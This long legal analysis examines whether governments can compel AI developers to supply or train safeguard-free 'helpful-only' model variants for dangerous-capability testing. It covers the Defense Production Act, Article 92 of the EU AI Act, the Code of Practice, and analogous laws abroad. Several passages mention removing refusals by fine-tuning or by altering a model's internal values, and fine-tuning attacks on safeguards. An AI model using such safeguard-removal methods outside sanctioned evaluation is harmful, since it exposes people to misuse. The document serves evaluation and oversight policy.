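A developer's more promising objection is that the government is using Title I to avoid the limits of Title VII. Congress put the power to gather information in Title VII, and a capability test produces information. The government could reply that the armed forces routinely pay for equipment tests, and that a test is still a service when its product is a report. This reply is convincing if the military plans to use the model or defend against it, but less so if a civilian regulator wants to examine every new model.

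Title I also works through contracts and orders, so the testing centre would have to become a customer. To use the priority or acceptance power, an agency would have to order something definite, such as four weeks of supervised access to a named model, and pay for it. This would usefully push whoever drafts the order to be specific, because an open-ended demand for "the model without safeguards" would be hard to write as a contract.

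### Youngstown and the limits of presidential power

If the Act does not cover a demand, the president might claim the power as commander in chief. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running despite an impending strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. The majority held that the president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither.

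Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out the framework now usually used to analyse such disputes. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An order for priority access to a model that a developer already supplies would probably fall into the first group. An order for an existing helpful-only model would too, if a court accepts that the developer supplies it or that the allocation power covers it.

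An order to train a new variant would fall into the first group only if Baker is wrong about the text. If he is right, the president would have to rely on Congress's silence, and a developer could argue that Congress has not been silent. Part of that argument would rest on the history of the Defense Production Act. In 1952 the act allowed the government to requisition property, but the government did not use that power against the steel mills because it considered the procedure too slow. The next year Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII and let the requisition power expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

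That history most helps a developer ordered to surrender its weights, whether or not the model already exists. The developer could argue that the government is trying to use Title I to recover a power that Congress let lapse in 1953. The history matters less if the government asks for supervised access, pays for it and leaves the weights where they are. *Youngstown* therefore gives an official another reason to ask for access to an existing model rather than a copy, and a strong reason not to rely on the president's own authority for anything new.

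### Whether the Act is still in force

Title I, including the power to compel in section 4511, expires on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Act dozens of times, and in December 2025 it extended the expiry date from 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few of the Act's provisions are exempt from the expiry date.

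It is unclear whether Congress renewed the Act again before the September deadline. It had at least two proposals to consider, neither of which appears to have become law. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act by five years and make several changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. One change would generally stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, which would hardly affect an order for a single test variant. In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed only to replace the expiry date with 30 September 2031.

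Congress could also extend the Defense Production Act for only a short time. The Act's earlier expiry date, 30 January 2026, coincided with the end of a stopgap funding law. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that a newer stopgap law, signed on 2 September, funds the government until 11 December and extends some unrelated powers to the same date. If Congress extended the Act in the same way, it could expire again within days.

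The administration has acted as though the Act is in force. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that President Trump invoked it on 22 October to let the Secretary of War expand petroleum capacity. The Energy Department also announced new projects under the Act that month. Spending on those projects is weak evidence that Congress renewed the Act, because Congress had already made the money available until September 2027. The president's memorandum is better evidence, but it concerns purchasing and financial support rather than the powers in Title I, and it cannot show whether Congress amended those powers.

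Anyone drafting or answering an order should first check the current expiry date in 50 U.S.C. 4564(a). The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones during the lapse, although they could arguably place further orders under contracts that already had a rating. In a similar lapse, an agency with no rated contract for model access could not use Title I to obtain even a helpful-only model that the developer already had.

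## What the European Commission can demand under the AI Act

Unlike American agencies, the European Commission has express statutory power to demand access to AI models. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine. However, "access" normally means access to something that exists, and the article does not mention making a new version for the evaluation.

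The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies headquartered in America, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission's power to demand access began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power yet. Article 92 does not require it to announce requests, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that it has made none.

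### What a request can cover

Article 92 allows evaluations for two purposes. The Commission can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models. A dangerous capability evaluation fits the second purpose, for which the Act does not require the Commission to try document requests first. Every request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, which would be a good time to ask whether a helpful-only model exists.

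Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August, access may include APIs, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the list is not exhaustive.

The easiest case is a helpful-only model that the developer's staff already use, because the Commission can ask to use it too as part of employee-level access. The developer might object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and that its helpful-only version is a research model it will never sell. The Commission could answer that it is evaluating the released model and using the helpful-only version to do so. The Commission's answer seems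 better, since employee-level access would be of little use if it excluded the versions that employees use to study the model.

The regulation does not define "system state", but the phrase plausibly includes a model's settings and internal values while it is running. Engineers can sometimes suppress refusals by changing those values during a conversation, without further training. Doing this would count as production, because the developer would need only the weights it already has.

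If the developer supplied a copy of the weights, the Commission or experts it appoints could make the variant themselves by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to weight access partly because it would let evaluators fine-tune and repurpose models. In discussing changes to a live model, BSA also called Article 92 "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". That point is less persuasive against fine-tuning an isolated copy, which is an ordinary way to measure what a model can do.

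Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the section of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying it in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. A small unit would have to rely on outside experts or the developer's own engineers to fine-tune a frontier model.

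### Whether a trained refusal is a constraint

The regulation also requires developers to ensure that access is "not subject to technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Whether the Commission can demand a new variant depends largely on what counts as a constraint.

On a narrow reading, developers only have to lift existing restrictions on access. The sentence concerns constraints on "the access provided", such as a content filter, a rate limit or a contract term that forbids questions about pathogens, whereas a trained refusal is part of the model itself. Nearby provisions support this reading. One lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of connection quality. Another requires developers to give access to all the "elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, and a developer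 cannot give access to an element that does not exist.

The regulation's legal status also limits what it can require. It is an implementing act, which the Commission adopts to carry out a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, argued that an implementing act cannot extend the powers in the law it implements. It was objecting to a provision on emergency measures, but the same principle applies here. If Article 92 gives only a right of access, the Commission cannot use the regulation to add a duty to train models.

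On a broad reading, developers must provide a model that does not refuse. The phrase "technical or other constraints" makes no exception for constraints inside the weights, and a constraint counts if it impedes the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals, for example, impeded SecureBio's DNA-screening test as completely as any filter could have. "Shall ensure" also implies a duty to achieve a result, even if that takes work. Because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities, an evaluation that cannot measure them would defeat the purpose of Article 92. EU courts give considerable weight to a law's purpose, so this is a serious argument.

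The Commission's need for a version that does not refuse is only a weak reason to conclude that the developer must train one, because the Commission could obtain the weights, or supervised use of a fine-tuning tool, and remove the refusals itself. A court would therefore probably hold that a developer may not withhold a helpful-only model it already has or block the Commission's own fine-tuning, but it probably would not require the developer to train a new model. The case for requiring that would be strongest if only the developer's engineers could operate its training systems.

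### How the text changed after consultation

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). PPC Land, BSA and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* all describe the draft's access provisions in some detail, but none mentions a ban on constraints that impede an evaluation. The Commission therefore probably added the ban after the consultation.

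| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the access requested | No test of necessity, according to BSA | Must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Weights and source code | Included | Included |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not the upper limit |
| Constraints on access | No clause reported | None that materially impede an appropriate evaluation |
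| Logs of the Commission's activity | Developer may have to "disable and remove" them | Developer may have to "disable" them |
| Delivery | Timely and effective | Without undue delay, covering all the elements the evaluation needs |

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) came closest of the responses to addressing safeguard-free variants. It recommended that the regulation expressly give the Commission both the version with guardrails and versions that reveal a model's capabilities before the developer applies safety measures. It accepted that the exact configurations would depend on how the developer builds its model.

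The Commission did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's wording. A developer can argue that the Commission considered a right to safeguard-free versions and decided against it. The Commission can reply that its ban on impeding constraints achieves the same result in more general terms. The developer's argument is slightly better, because the Commission had suitable wording available and didn't use it. Even the Institute's wording would have covered existing versions more clearly than new ones.

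Industry groups wanted less access. CCIA Europe called the draft's list disproportionate and argued that the Commission should seek model access only as a last resort, preferably through an API. BSA wanted the Commission to delete the references to weights and employee-level access. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) supported the regulation's aims but noted that access had "no explicit upper bound" and suggested limiting it to what is necessary and proportionate. The Commission kept weights and employee-level access on the list but added a requirement that access be "appropriate". This is weaker than the limit the actuaries proposed, but a developer could still cite it against a demand for new training that the evaluation does not need.

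AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that employee-level access sets "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land. The complaint is accurate for helpful-only models, because a developer whose staff use one may have to share it, while a competitor that never made one has nothing to share.

### "If it exists" in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet the Act's duties. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and Meta declined, according to PPC Land. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act, but may show compliance in other ways.

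The Code mentions helpful-only models in two places, and each time adds the words "if it exists":

- **Measure 3.5** applies after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists".
- **Appendix 3.4** applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before release. It gives evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, with the same example and the same qualification. Appendix 3.5 extends this access to outside evaluators.

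Both provisions have exceptions. A developer does not have to involve outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment or, before release, if an early search finds nobody qualified. The developer does not have to give evaluators a copy of the weights, because access through an API or on its premises is enough under Measure 3.5.

The phrase "if it exists" qualifies only the example of a helpful-only model. The duty itself is to provide the version with the fewest safety mitigations, so a signatory without a helpful-only model must still provide its least restricted version, even if that is only the public model with its filters off. But the phrase makes it very hard to argue that these provisions require a developer to train a helpful-only model for evaluators.

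According to the Code's glossary, a model may have many versions, and "model" generally includes the most advanced versions with limited or no safety mitigations. The Commission could cite this to argue that its power to access "the general-purpose AI model concerned" under Article 92 covers a helpful-only version. However, a voluntary code cannot change the meaning of a statute, and under the glossary's own terms, the Act's definitions take precedence.

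Appendix 3.4 also requires enough time for testing, and suggests that at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse the tests is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that has to prepare a variant first should start early enough to leave evaluators that full period.

Earlier drafts treated helpful-only models differently. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on which participants could comment until January 2025, lists, in its measure on elicitation, techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. They include fine-tuning, disabling safeguards and using "base models or helpful-only models", without the words "if it exists". For the most serious risks, the draft also proposes that developers aim to spend, on average, 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest internal project outside safety.

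The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) simplified the Code by dropping the numerical targets and moving the detailed measures into separate documents. The final version no longer lists helpful-only models among the elicitation techniques, but includes them in the provisions on access, with the qualification attached. Fine-tuning remains among the techniques, with no such qualification.

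### How the elicitation duty can produce a variant

Appendix 3.2 of the final Code requires developers to test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating them. Fine-tuning is one of its examples. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenarios they have identified. This duty can lead a developer to make a safeguard-free variant without any order from the Commission:

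1. The developer identifies a scenario in which, for example, criminals steal the weights and use the model to plan a biological attack.
2. It considers what those criminals could do to the model. The Code's definition of a non-state attacker, which it uses to set security goals, describes roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could plausibly fine-tune a stolen model to stop refusing.
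3. To match the group's abilities, the developer fine-tunes a copy of its own model in the same way and tests it.
4. The variant now exists. Outside evaluators can claim access to it under the Code, and the Commission can ask for the same access as the staff who ran the tests.

Other parts of the Code also push developers toward building safeguard-free variants. Each signatory's report to the AI Office must compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks with the model "fully elicited", which is hard to do credibly if the model refused most of the questions. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test whether their safeguards withstand attack, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. A developer whose fine-tuning attack succeeds has produced a variant without those safeguards. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to fix refusals that may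 lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates".

The duty does not always require a new variant. Fine-tuning is an example rather than a requirement, and a developer might get past the refusals with well-designed prompts. A company that keeps its weights secure and does not sell fine-tuning could argue that realistic misusers can only send requests to the public product. A developer that publishes its weights cannot make that argument. The argument is also weak for companies with the most capable models, if they accept that a determined state could steal the weights. Once leading developers routinely test helpful-only models, as Anthropic does, a competitor that does not will find it harder to claim that its testing is state of the art.

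A developer could also delete the variant after the tests, and the law may give companies a reason to do so. The AI Office would still have evidence that the developer had made the variant, because signatories must describe how they elicited the model and what access they gave their evaluators.

### Fines and corrective measures

Article 55 of the Act legally requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission's preliminary guidance on AI agents cites the matching requirement in Appendix 3.2 of the Code as one of the provisions that put the Act's risk-management duties into practice. Developers that have not signed the Code should therefore expect the Commission to look for something comparable.

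Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide access to its model or for breaching the Act's other duties. A developer that refuses to train a new variant has a good defence to a charge of denying access. That defence would not help if the Commission found that the developer had never adequately tested its model, because the fine would then be for breaching Article 55.

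Article 55 is the more promising legal basis for making a developer build a new variant, because it requires the developer to do the testing. It is also less direct, since the Commission could object to inadequate testing but would struggle to insist on a helpful-only model if another method worked as well.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective measures, such as reducing a systemic risk or withdrawing a model from the market. This is a poor basis for ordering a safeguard-free variant, because removing safeguards does not reduce the risk. But it gives the Commission leverage, because a developer that faced losing the European market might well agree to train a variant that the Commission could not have ordered. The regulation's provision on interim measures adds to this leverage by letting the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases, on a preliminary finding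 that the developer has broken the Act. CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives no such power over general-purpose models and asked the Commission to remove the provision, but the Commission kept it.

### Objections under the EU Charter

In the United States, a developer could argue that an order to create a variant compels speech. In Europe, it would more naturally rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, including intellectual property. The EU may limit both rights under Article 52 of the Charter if the limit is "provided for by law", is proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact.

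An order for access to an existing helpful-only model would probably pass that test, because Article 92 clearly provides for access and the purpose is to prevent serious harm. An order to train a new variant would be easier to challenge. The developer could argue that no law clearly provides for it, and that it is disproportionate because the Commission could fine-tune the model itself or study the developer's test records. These objections give a court another reason to prefer the narrow reading of the ban on constraints.

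A developer might also invoke the protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company hand over existing documents, even incriminating ones, but could not compel answers that amounted to admitting an infringement. The case suggests that EU law can treat existing evidence differently from evidence a company must create for investigators. But a model variant is not an admission, and a high score on a hacking test does not itself establish that the developer broke the law.

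The remaining objections concern procedure. AI & Partners invoked Article 47 of the Charter, the right to an effective remedy, because the draft gave developers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final regulation lets a developer ask for more time and raise concerns about the outside experts, but adds no procedure for contesting the access itself. The developer also has no right to see the Commission's file until the Commission issues preliminary findings.

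A developer can ask the EU courts to annul a decision requesting access, but the decision stays in force during the case unless the developer separately persuades a judge to suspend it. A developer ordered to create a variant may therefore have to train it before a court rules, as under the Defense Production Act.

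## Laws that expressly order companies to build or test something new

The AI Act gives the Commission a clear right of access to models but no clear right to have one trained. Some laws in other fields go further. Australia and the UK let ministers order technology companies to build new capabilities for police and intelligence agencies. Product regulators can make a company produce new evidence about what it sells, and sometimes build a new version of the product to get that evidence. The wording of these laws shows what a court would expect to find in a law before ordering a developer to train a safeguard-free variant, although legislators did not write them with AI models in mind.

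### Australia's two kinds of notice

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 added a scheme to telecommunications law for getting technical help from companies. *How the Australian government overcomes encryption*, a law firm's guide, describes the scheme's three instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already give. A technical capability notice can require a company to build a capability it lacks. In the terms used for AI models, an assistance notice resembles compelled production, and a capability notice is compelled creation.

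A capability notice requires a stricter procedure than an assistance notice. The head of a police force or of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, can give an assistance notice after consulting the company, but only the Attorney-General can give a capability notice, at an agency's request and with the communications minister's approval. The company normally has at least 28 days to respond to the proposal. It can insist on an assessment by a retired judge and a security-cleared technical expert, who must consider whether a less intrusive measure would work. The notice lapses after 180 days unless it sets another date, up to a year away.

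Either notice must be for enforcing serious criminal law or protecting national security, and must help an agency do something it already has legal power to do. The Act covers online services with users in Australia, so it probably applies to companies that offer AI chatbots. ASIO might argue that it needs to know what a terrorist could learn from a model. A civilian testing body could not use the scheme, because it is not one of the agencies that can ask for a notice.

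The Act also bars notices that would require a company to build a systemic weakness into electronic protection or stop it from fixing one. The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness that a company introduces selectively to technology connected with a particular person. A notice might therefore lawfully require a company to alter one suspect's phone, but it could not require the company to weaken the operating system on every phone.

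A separate limit matters more for AI. The Department of Home Affairs explains that the government cannot compel a company to build a capability to remove electronic protection. Parliament therefore gave ministers an express power to order companies to build new capabilities, but excluded roughly the kind of software that the FBI wanted from Apple in 2016.

A court would probably find that a trained refusal is not an electronic protection, so the limit wouldn't cover it. The Act's definition mentions authentication and encryption, which keep people away from data, whereas a refusal withholds help from someone who already has access to the model. But the definition is not exhaustive, and a developer could fairly argue that removing refusals would also force a company to defeat its own security, which is what Parliament was worried about.

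By default, the government pays a company's reasonable costs of complying with a notice, and the company makes no profit from it. The Attorney-General can set this rule aside in the public interest. Each capability notice must name an official to negotiate the costs, and an arbitrator can settle the terms if the two sides disagree.

A company that does not comply with a notice risks a civil penalty of more than A$15 million. It can ask a court to review the decision, or show that complying in another country would break that country's law, which could matter to a developer whose engineers are in California. The duty also applies only "to the extent that the provider is capable" of complying, but it is unclear how much this limit helps a company when the notice orders it to build a capability it lacks.

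Agencies have rarely used the compulsory powers. The Department of Home Affairs counted 58 voluntary requests and no compulsory notices in 2024–25. The year before, agencies made 60 requests and issued no capability notices and two assistance notices, both from the federal police. The two notices were that force's first, and only the New South Wales police had used the compulsory power before, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*. The figures cover police and crime agencies but not ASIO, so they don't rule out that a company has received a capability notice.

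Supporters of the scheme could argue that companies cooperate because they know a notice may follow, while critics could argue that police manage well enough without the power to make companies build things. The figures fit both explanations, but they suggest that a government can enact such a power and then get most of what it wants by asking, much as CAISI has done with AI developers.

### Technical capability notices in the UK

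British law goes further than Australian law because it expressly covers the removal of encryption. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Secretary of State can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice to ensure the operator can help when an agency later obtains a warrant or other authorisation. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers, must approve the decision to give the notice as necessary and proportionate.

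*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list what a notice can require of an operator. The operator may have to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" any systems it needs to intercept communications and, where reasonably practicable, to remove electronic protection that it applied itself. By default, it must be able to intercept the communications of one in every 10,000 of its UK users at the same time, and to begin within one working day of receiving a warrant.

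British law uses verbs like "modify" and "develop", which the American statutes lack. A British court would therefore not have to infer from a word such as "access" or "assistance" whether a notice can require new engineering work.

Before giving a notice, the Secretary of State must consult the company and consider the cost and technical feasibility of complying. A notice expires after two years unless the government renews or extends it, and the company must not reveal the notice's existence without permission. Part 9 of the Act requires the government to contribute to the company's costs. The government decides the amount, but it "must never be nil".

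A company can also refer a notice back for review. It does not have to comply during the review, but it must not change its services in ways that would make it less able to help. A similar rule for AI would let a developer contest an order while preventing it from deleting a helpful-only checkpoint.

This broad power is poorly suited to testing models. Notices exist so that companies can help with warrants, which authorise agencies to obtain communications or data. An official testing whether a model could help design a pathogen would not be seeking anyone's communications.

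### The dispute over Apple's encrypted backups

The best-known British notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the protected data even when it receives a warrant. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access under warrant to users' data worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew the setting from the UK the following month and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases.

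The US government objected on behalf of its citizens. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. The Home Office reportedly gave Apple a new notice in September, limited to British users. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances", according to Computer Weekly.

Apple began a second claim in July 2026. The government argued that even confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The tribunal rejected that argument on 19 November (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), partly because it inferred that officials had authorised briefings to the press (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). It confirmed that Apple had received a notice but did not publish the notice's terms or decide whether it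 was lawful.

That decision is unlikely before the first half of 2027, when the parties expect a full hearing, according to Carmichael and colleagues. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on as of 21 November 2026. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though Apple had apparently set no deadline.

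The government denies asking for anything new. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help investigators. This is true of ordinary iCloud accounts, whose keys Apple holds. For accounts with the stronger setting, Apple would have to redesign the product or stop offering it. An AI regulator could similarly describe an order as asking a developer to "maintain" the model it had before refusal training. That description would be accurate only if the developer had kept a usable checkpoint, since otherwise it would have to train one.

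An order of this kind would also work less well for a safety regulator than for investigators, because a company can respond by withdrawing the product or feature. Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting, and investigators may be content with that, since British users' data becomes readable again. If an AI developer withdrew its model from the country, the regulator would have no test result, and people elsewhere could still misuse the model.

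In the second claim, Apple disputes whether the government can use its powers under the Act to regulate the security and privacy services a company offers. If Apple wins on that point, even a statute with verbs as broad as "modify" and "develop" may not let officials dictate the design of a product. An AI developer could then argue that the power to require technical help does not let officials decide how the company trains its models. That argument would be weaker against an order for a separate test variant, because the public model would not change.

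### Chemical test orders

Under product laws, regulators seek evidence that only the company selling the product is well placed to produce. Section 4 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require a chemical's manufacturers and processors to test it. Since 2016 the EPA has been able to do this by order, without first writing a regulation. It can issue an order when, for example, it needs the results to evaluate the chemical's risks.

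The statute expressly authorises the agency to require "the development of new information", so the agency can demand new experiments as well as reports. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand reports but leaves unclear whether it can també demand new experiments. An AI statute with the same wording as the first would plainly let a regulator order a developer to run a dangerous-capability evaluation and report the scores.

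It is less clear that such words would let the regulator order a new model. A chemical company usually tests a substance that it already makes. It may have to prepare a sample of known purity, but it does not have to invent a different chemical. Section 4 is therefore a good precedent for ordering companies to test something, but only a partial one for ordering them to create something new. A developer could offer to test its least restricted existing version, and the law would need further wording for the regulator to require a fine-tuned one.

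Congress requires the EPA to explain, for each order, why it needs new information and how it used the information already available. The agency must normally start with simpler tests and require more advanced ones only if the results justify them. Companies pay for the tests but can share the costs, and the agency can exempt a company if someone else is already producing the same data. A company can usually keep selling the chemical during testing, because the order does not formally make testing a condition of sale, but it faces daily penalties if it refuses to run the tests.

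In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), a trade association challenged an EPA order to test whether 1,1,2-trichloroethane, an industrial chemical, harms bird reproduction. The D.C. Circuit set the order aside and sent it back to the agency because the EPA had not supported it with substantial evidence and could not rely on material outside the public record to do so. The court did not question Congress's power to compel tests, and the EPA could try again with better reasons.

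The ruling depends on the wording of the chemicals statute, so it would not automatically apply to AI. But it would worry anyone planning to order tests based on secret intelligence or on the classified process that decides which AI models are "covered". If Congress copied the chemicals statute, including its rule on evidence, the government might have to publish enough of its reasoning for a court to review.

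### Medicines reformulated for children

Paediatric drug law comes closest to ordering a company to make a new version of a product for testing. Many medicines reach the market as tablets that a small child may be unable to swallow or that contain too large a dose. A company cannot study such a medicine in toddlers until it has made a liquid or other suitable form.

In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a regulation that required companies to study certain drugs in children and allowed the agency to insist on a formulation suitable for them. The agency relied on its general powers over drug safety and labelling. A federal court struck the regulation down in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. FDA* (2002), finding that Congress had let the agency regulate drugs for the uses their makers claimed but not demand studies of other uses. Congress responded the next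 year with the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which expressly gave the FDA the power to require studies in children.

This history gives an AI regulator reason to doubt that a general statute would let it order a company to create something new. The FDA lost even though it had a sympathetic purpose, long experience of the industry and control over whether each drug could be sold. The comparison with AI is close, because no developer markets its model for building weapons, and a regulator testing for that use would be testing for something the developer disclaims.

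Under the 2003 law, a company that seeks approval for a new active ingredient, or for certain changes to an existing drug such as a new use or dosage form, must submit data gathered "using appropriate formulations for each age group". If no suitable formulation exists, the company must try to make one at its own expense. The FDA can also order studies of drugs already on the market, but in narrower circumstances.

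The FDA can postpone the required studies in children so that adults need not wait for the drug. It can waive them if they are impossible or highly impracticable, or if there is strong evidence that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in children. A company can also get a partial waiver by showing that "reasonable attempts to produce a pediatric formulation" have failed. The company must document the reasons, and the FDA publishes them if it grants the waiver.

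That last provision would work well for AI. A regulator could require a developer to make a reasonable attempt to produce a version that does not refuse, and to publish an explanation if it fails. This would be fairer than the EU Code's "if it exists" condition, which requires nothing more from a developer that has never tried. It would also avoid punishing a company whose fine-tuned variant was too damaged to give useful results.

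European medicines law imposes a similar duty. A company seeking approval for a new medicine normally needs an agreed paediatric investigation plan, which must describe any measures to adapt the formulation for children. Under both EU and US law, companies that complete the required or requested studies are also rewarded, usually with six extra months of protection from competitors. An AI law could offer a comparable reward, such as faster review, to developers that supply a helpful-only model early.

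### Radio samples and test modes

A manufacturer generally cannot sell a phone or wireless router in the United States until the device has gone through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorisation process. Under 47 C.F.R. 2.945, the FCC can require an applicant for certification to submit sample units for measurement, and can also ask for samples once the device is on sale. The company pays for shipping, but can object that the equipment's size, weight or power needs make sending it impractical.

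An ordinary sample can be hard to measure because many radios transmit in short bursts, or only in response to a network signal. Laboratories therefore often use special test software that holds the device on one channel at full power. This resembles switching off an AI model's filters, because the software suspends the normal controls on the device's behaviour without changing its hardware.

The FCC's rule covers supplying equipment, so it is weak authority for a duty to write new software. Manufacturers provide test modes largely because they need the measurements to get their products approved. The rule is a sound precedent for requiring a sample as a condition of market access, and the test software shows that such a requirement can lead a company to make something nobody expressly ordered.

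A router that transmits outside its approved settings can interfere with the weather radar that airports rely on, so the FCC requires manufacturers of certain 5 GHz devices to stop outsiders from reprogramming them to operate outside their approved limits. The same regulator can therefore accept a test mode in the laboratory and require the manufacturer to prevent the public from operating the device with similar freedom.

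### What these laws have in common

| Law | Trigger | What the company must make | Who pays | Main defences | Condition of selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian capability notice | Serious crime or national security, at an agency's request | A new capability, but not one to remove electronic protection | Usually the government | Not feasible or proportionate, systemic weakness, conflict with foreign law | No |
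| UK capability notice | A need to be ready for warrants | Systems for interception and, where practicable, decryption | The company, with a government contribution | Not feasible or proportionate, review of the notice | No, though withdrawing a feature may satisfy it |
| US chemical test order | The EPA needs data, for example to evaluate a risk | New test results | Manufacturers and processors | Data already exist, exemption, too little evidence for the order | Not formally |
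| US paediatric studies | An application to approve a new drug or certain changes | Studies and, if needed, a formulation that children can take | The applicant | Waiver, including for failed attempts, or postponement | Largely, though approval can come first |
| US radio samples | An application for certification, or a later request | A sample unit, often with a test mode | The applicant | Impractical to ship | Yes |

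Each law that compels new work uses a verb for it, such as "develop", "modify" or "produce". A legislator who wanted to require helpful-only models could do the same in one sentence. The Defense Production Act and Article 92 contain no such verb, which is harder to explain as an oversight given that other laws do. The omission doesn't prove that Congress or the EU meant to exclude new training, but it helps a developer argue persuasively that they did.

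Most of the laws also excuse a company that cannot reasonably do the work. A capability notice must be technically feasible, and a drug company can be excused by showing that its attempts at a formulation failed. An AI order without such an exception would seem harsh by comparison, especially if it applied to a small developer that had never trained a helpful-only model.

Who pays depends on the purpose of the work. Australia and the UK contribute to the company's costs because it is helping with the state's own investigations. The product laws make the company pay because the tests concern risks that its product creates. A dangerous capability evaluation is closer to product testing, so a legislature could reasonably make the developer pay. The case for public funding would be much stronger if the armed forces wanted the variant for their own planning.

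Tying the duty to market access also makes it easier to defend in an American court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company argued that the government had taken its trade secrets by using and disclosing its safety data. The Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the data the company submitted knowing the conditions, because the company received a valuable registration in return. The Court narrowed that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. But it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards.

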